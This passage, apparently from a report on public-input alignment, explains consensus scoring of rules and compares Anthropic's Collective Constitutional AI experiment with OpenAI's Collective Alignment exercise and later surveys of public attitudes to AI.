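Suppose the larger group contains 90% of participants. If 95% of that group and 20% of the smaller group support a rule, it has 87.5% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.19. A rule supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so the second rule would pass and the first would fail, despite having more support overall. Scoring rules this way protects a minority that a simple majority vote would override, but only if its members vote differently enough to form their own group.

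The method also leaves out the most divisive questions. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, and the researchers included neither position in the public's rules. Where those rules don't address a question, the model's earlier training still influences the answer.

Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public's rules and one on its own. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas. The public's rules put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on them showed slightly less social bias on a standard test, especially about disability. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the models did equally well in language and mathematics.

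On opinion questions, both models matched liberals better than conservatives, and the publicly informed model generally matched Americans' survey answers slightly less well than the other model. Multiple-choice tests of opinion have the weaknesses that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified, so these results may be a poor guide to the models' ordinary replies. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's rules may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

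OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to read English. They each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, and ranked four answers to each prompt. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover different views.

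OpenAI compared these choices with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

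Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the updates concerned political content. Participants never voted on the final wording, so nobody checked whether the new rules matched what participants had meant. In Coyne's terms, their rankings served as evidence. Participants had no authority, because OpenAI had not agreed to follow their decisions.

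OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this work. Anthropic's more recent projects have been much larger, but they cover people's hopes and fears rather than particular rules. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents interviews that an AI interviewer conducted in December 2025 across 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviews were conducted in far more languages than OpenAI's exercise, but they included only people who already used Claude and agreed to talk.

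The Public Record also includes people who don't use AI. Only 15% of its respondents said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Anthropic calls the survey a baseline and plans to repeat it, but its announcement doesn't describe any change to Claude's training or constitution based on the answers.
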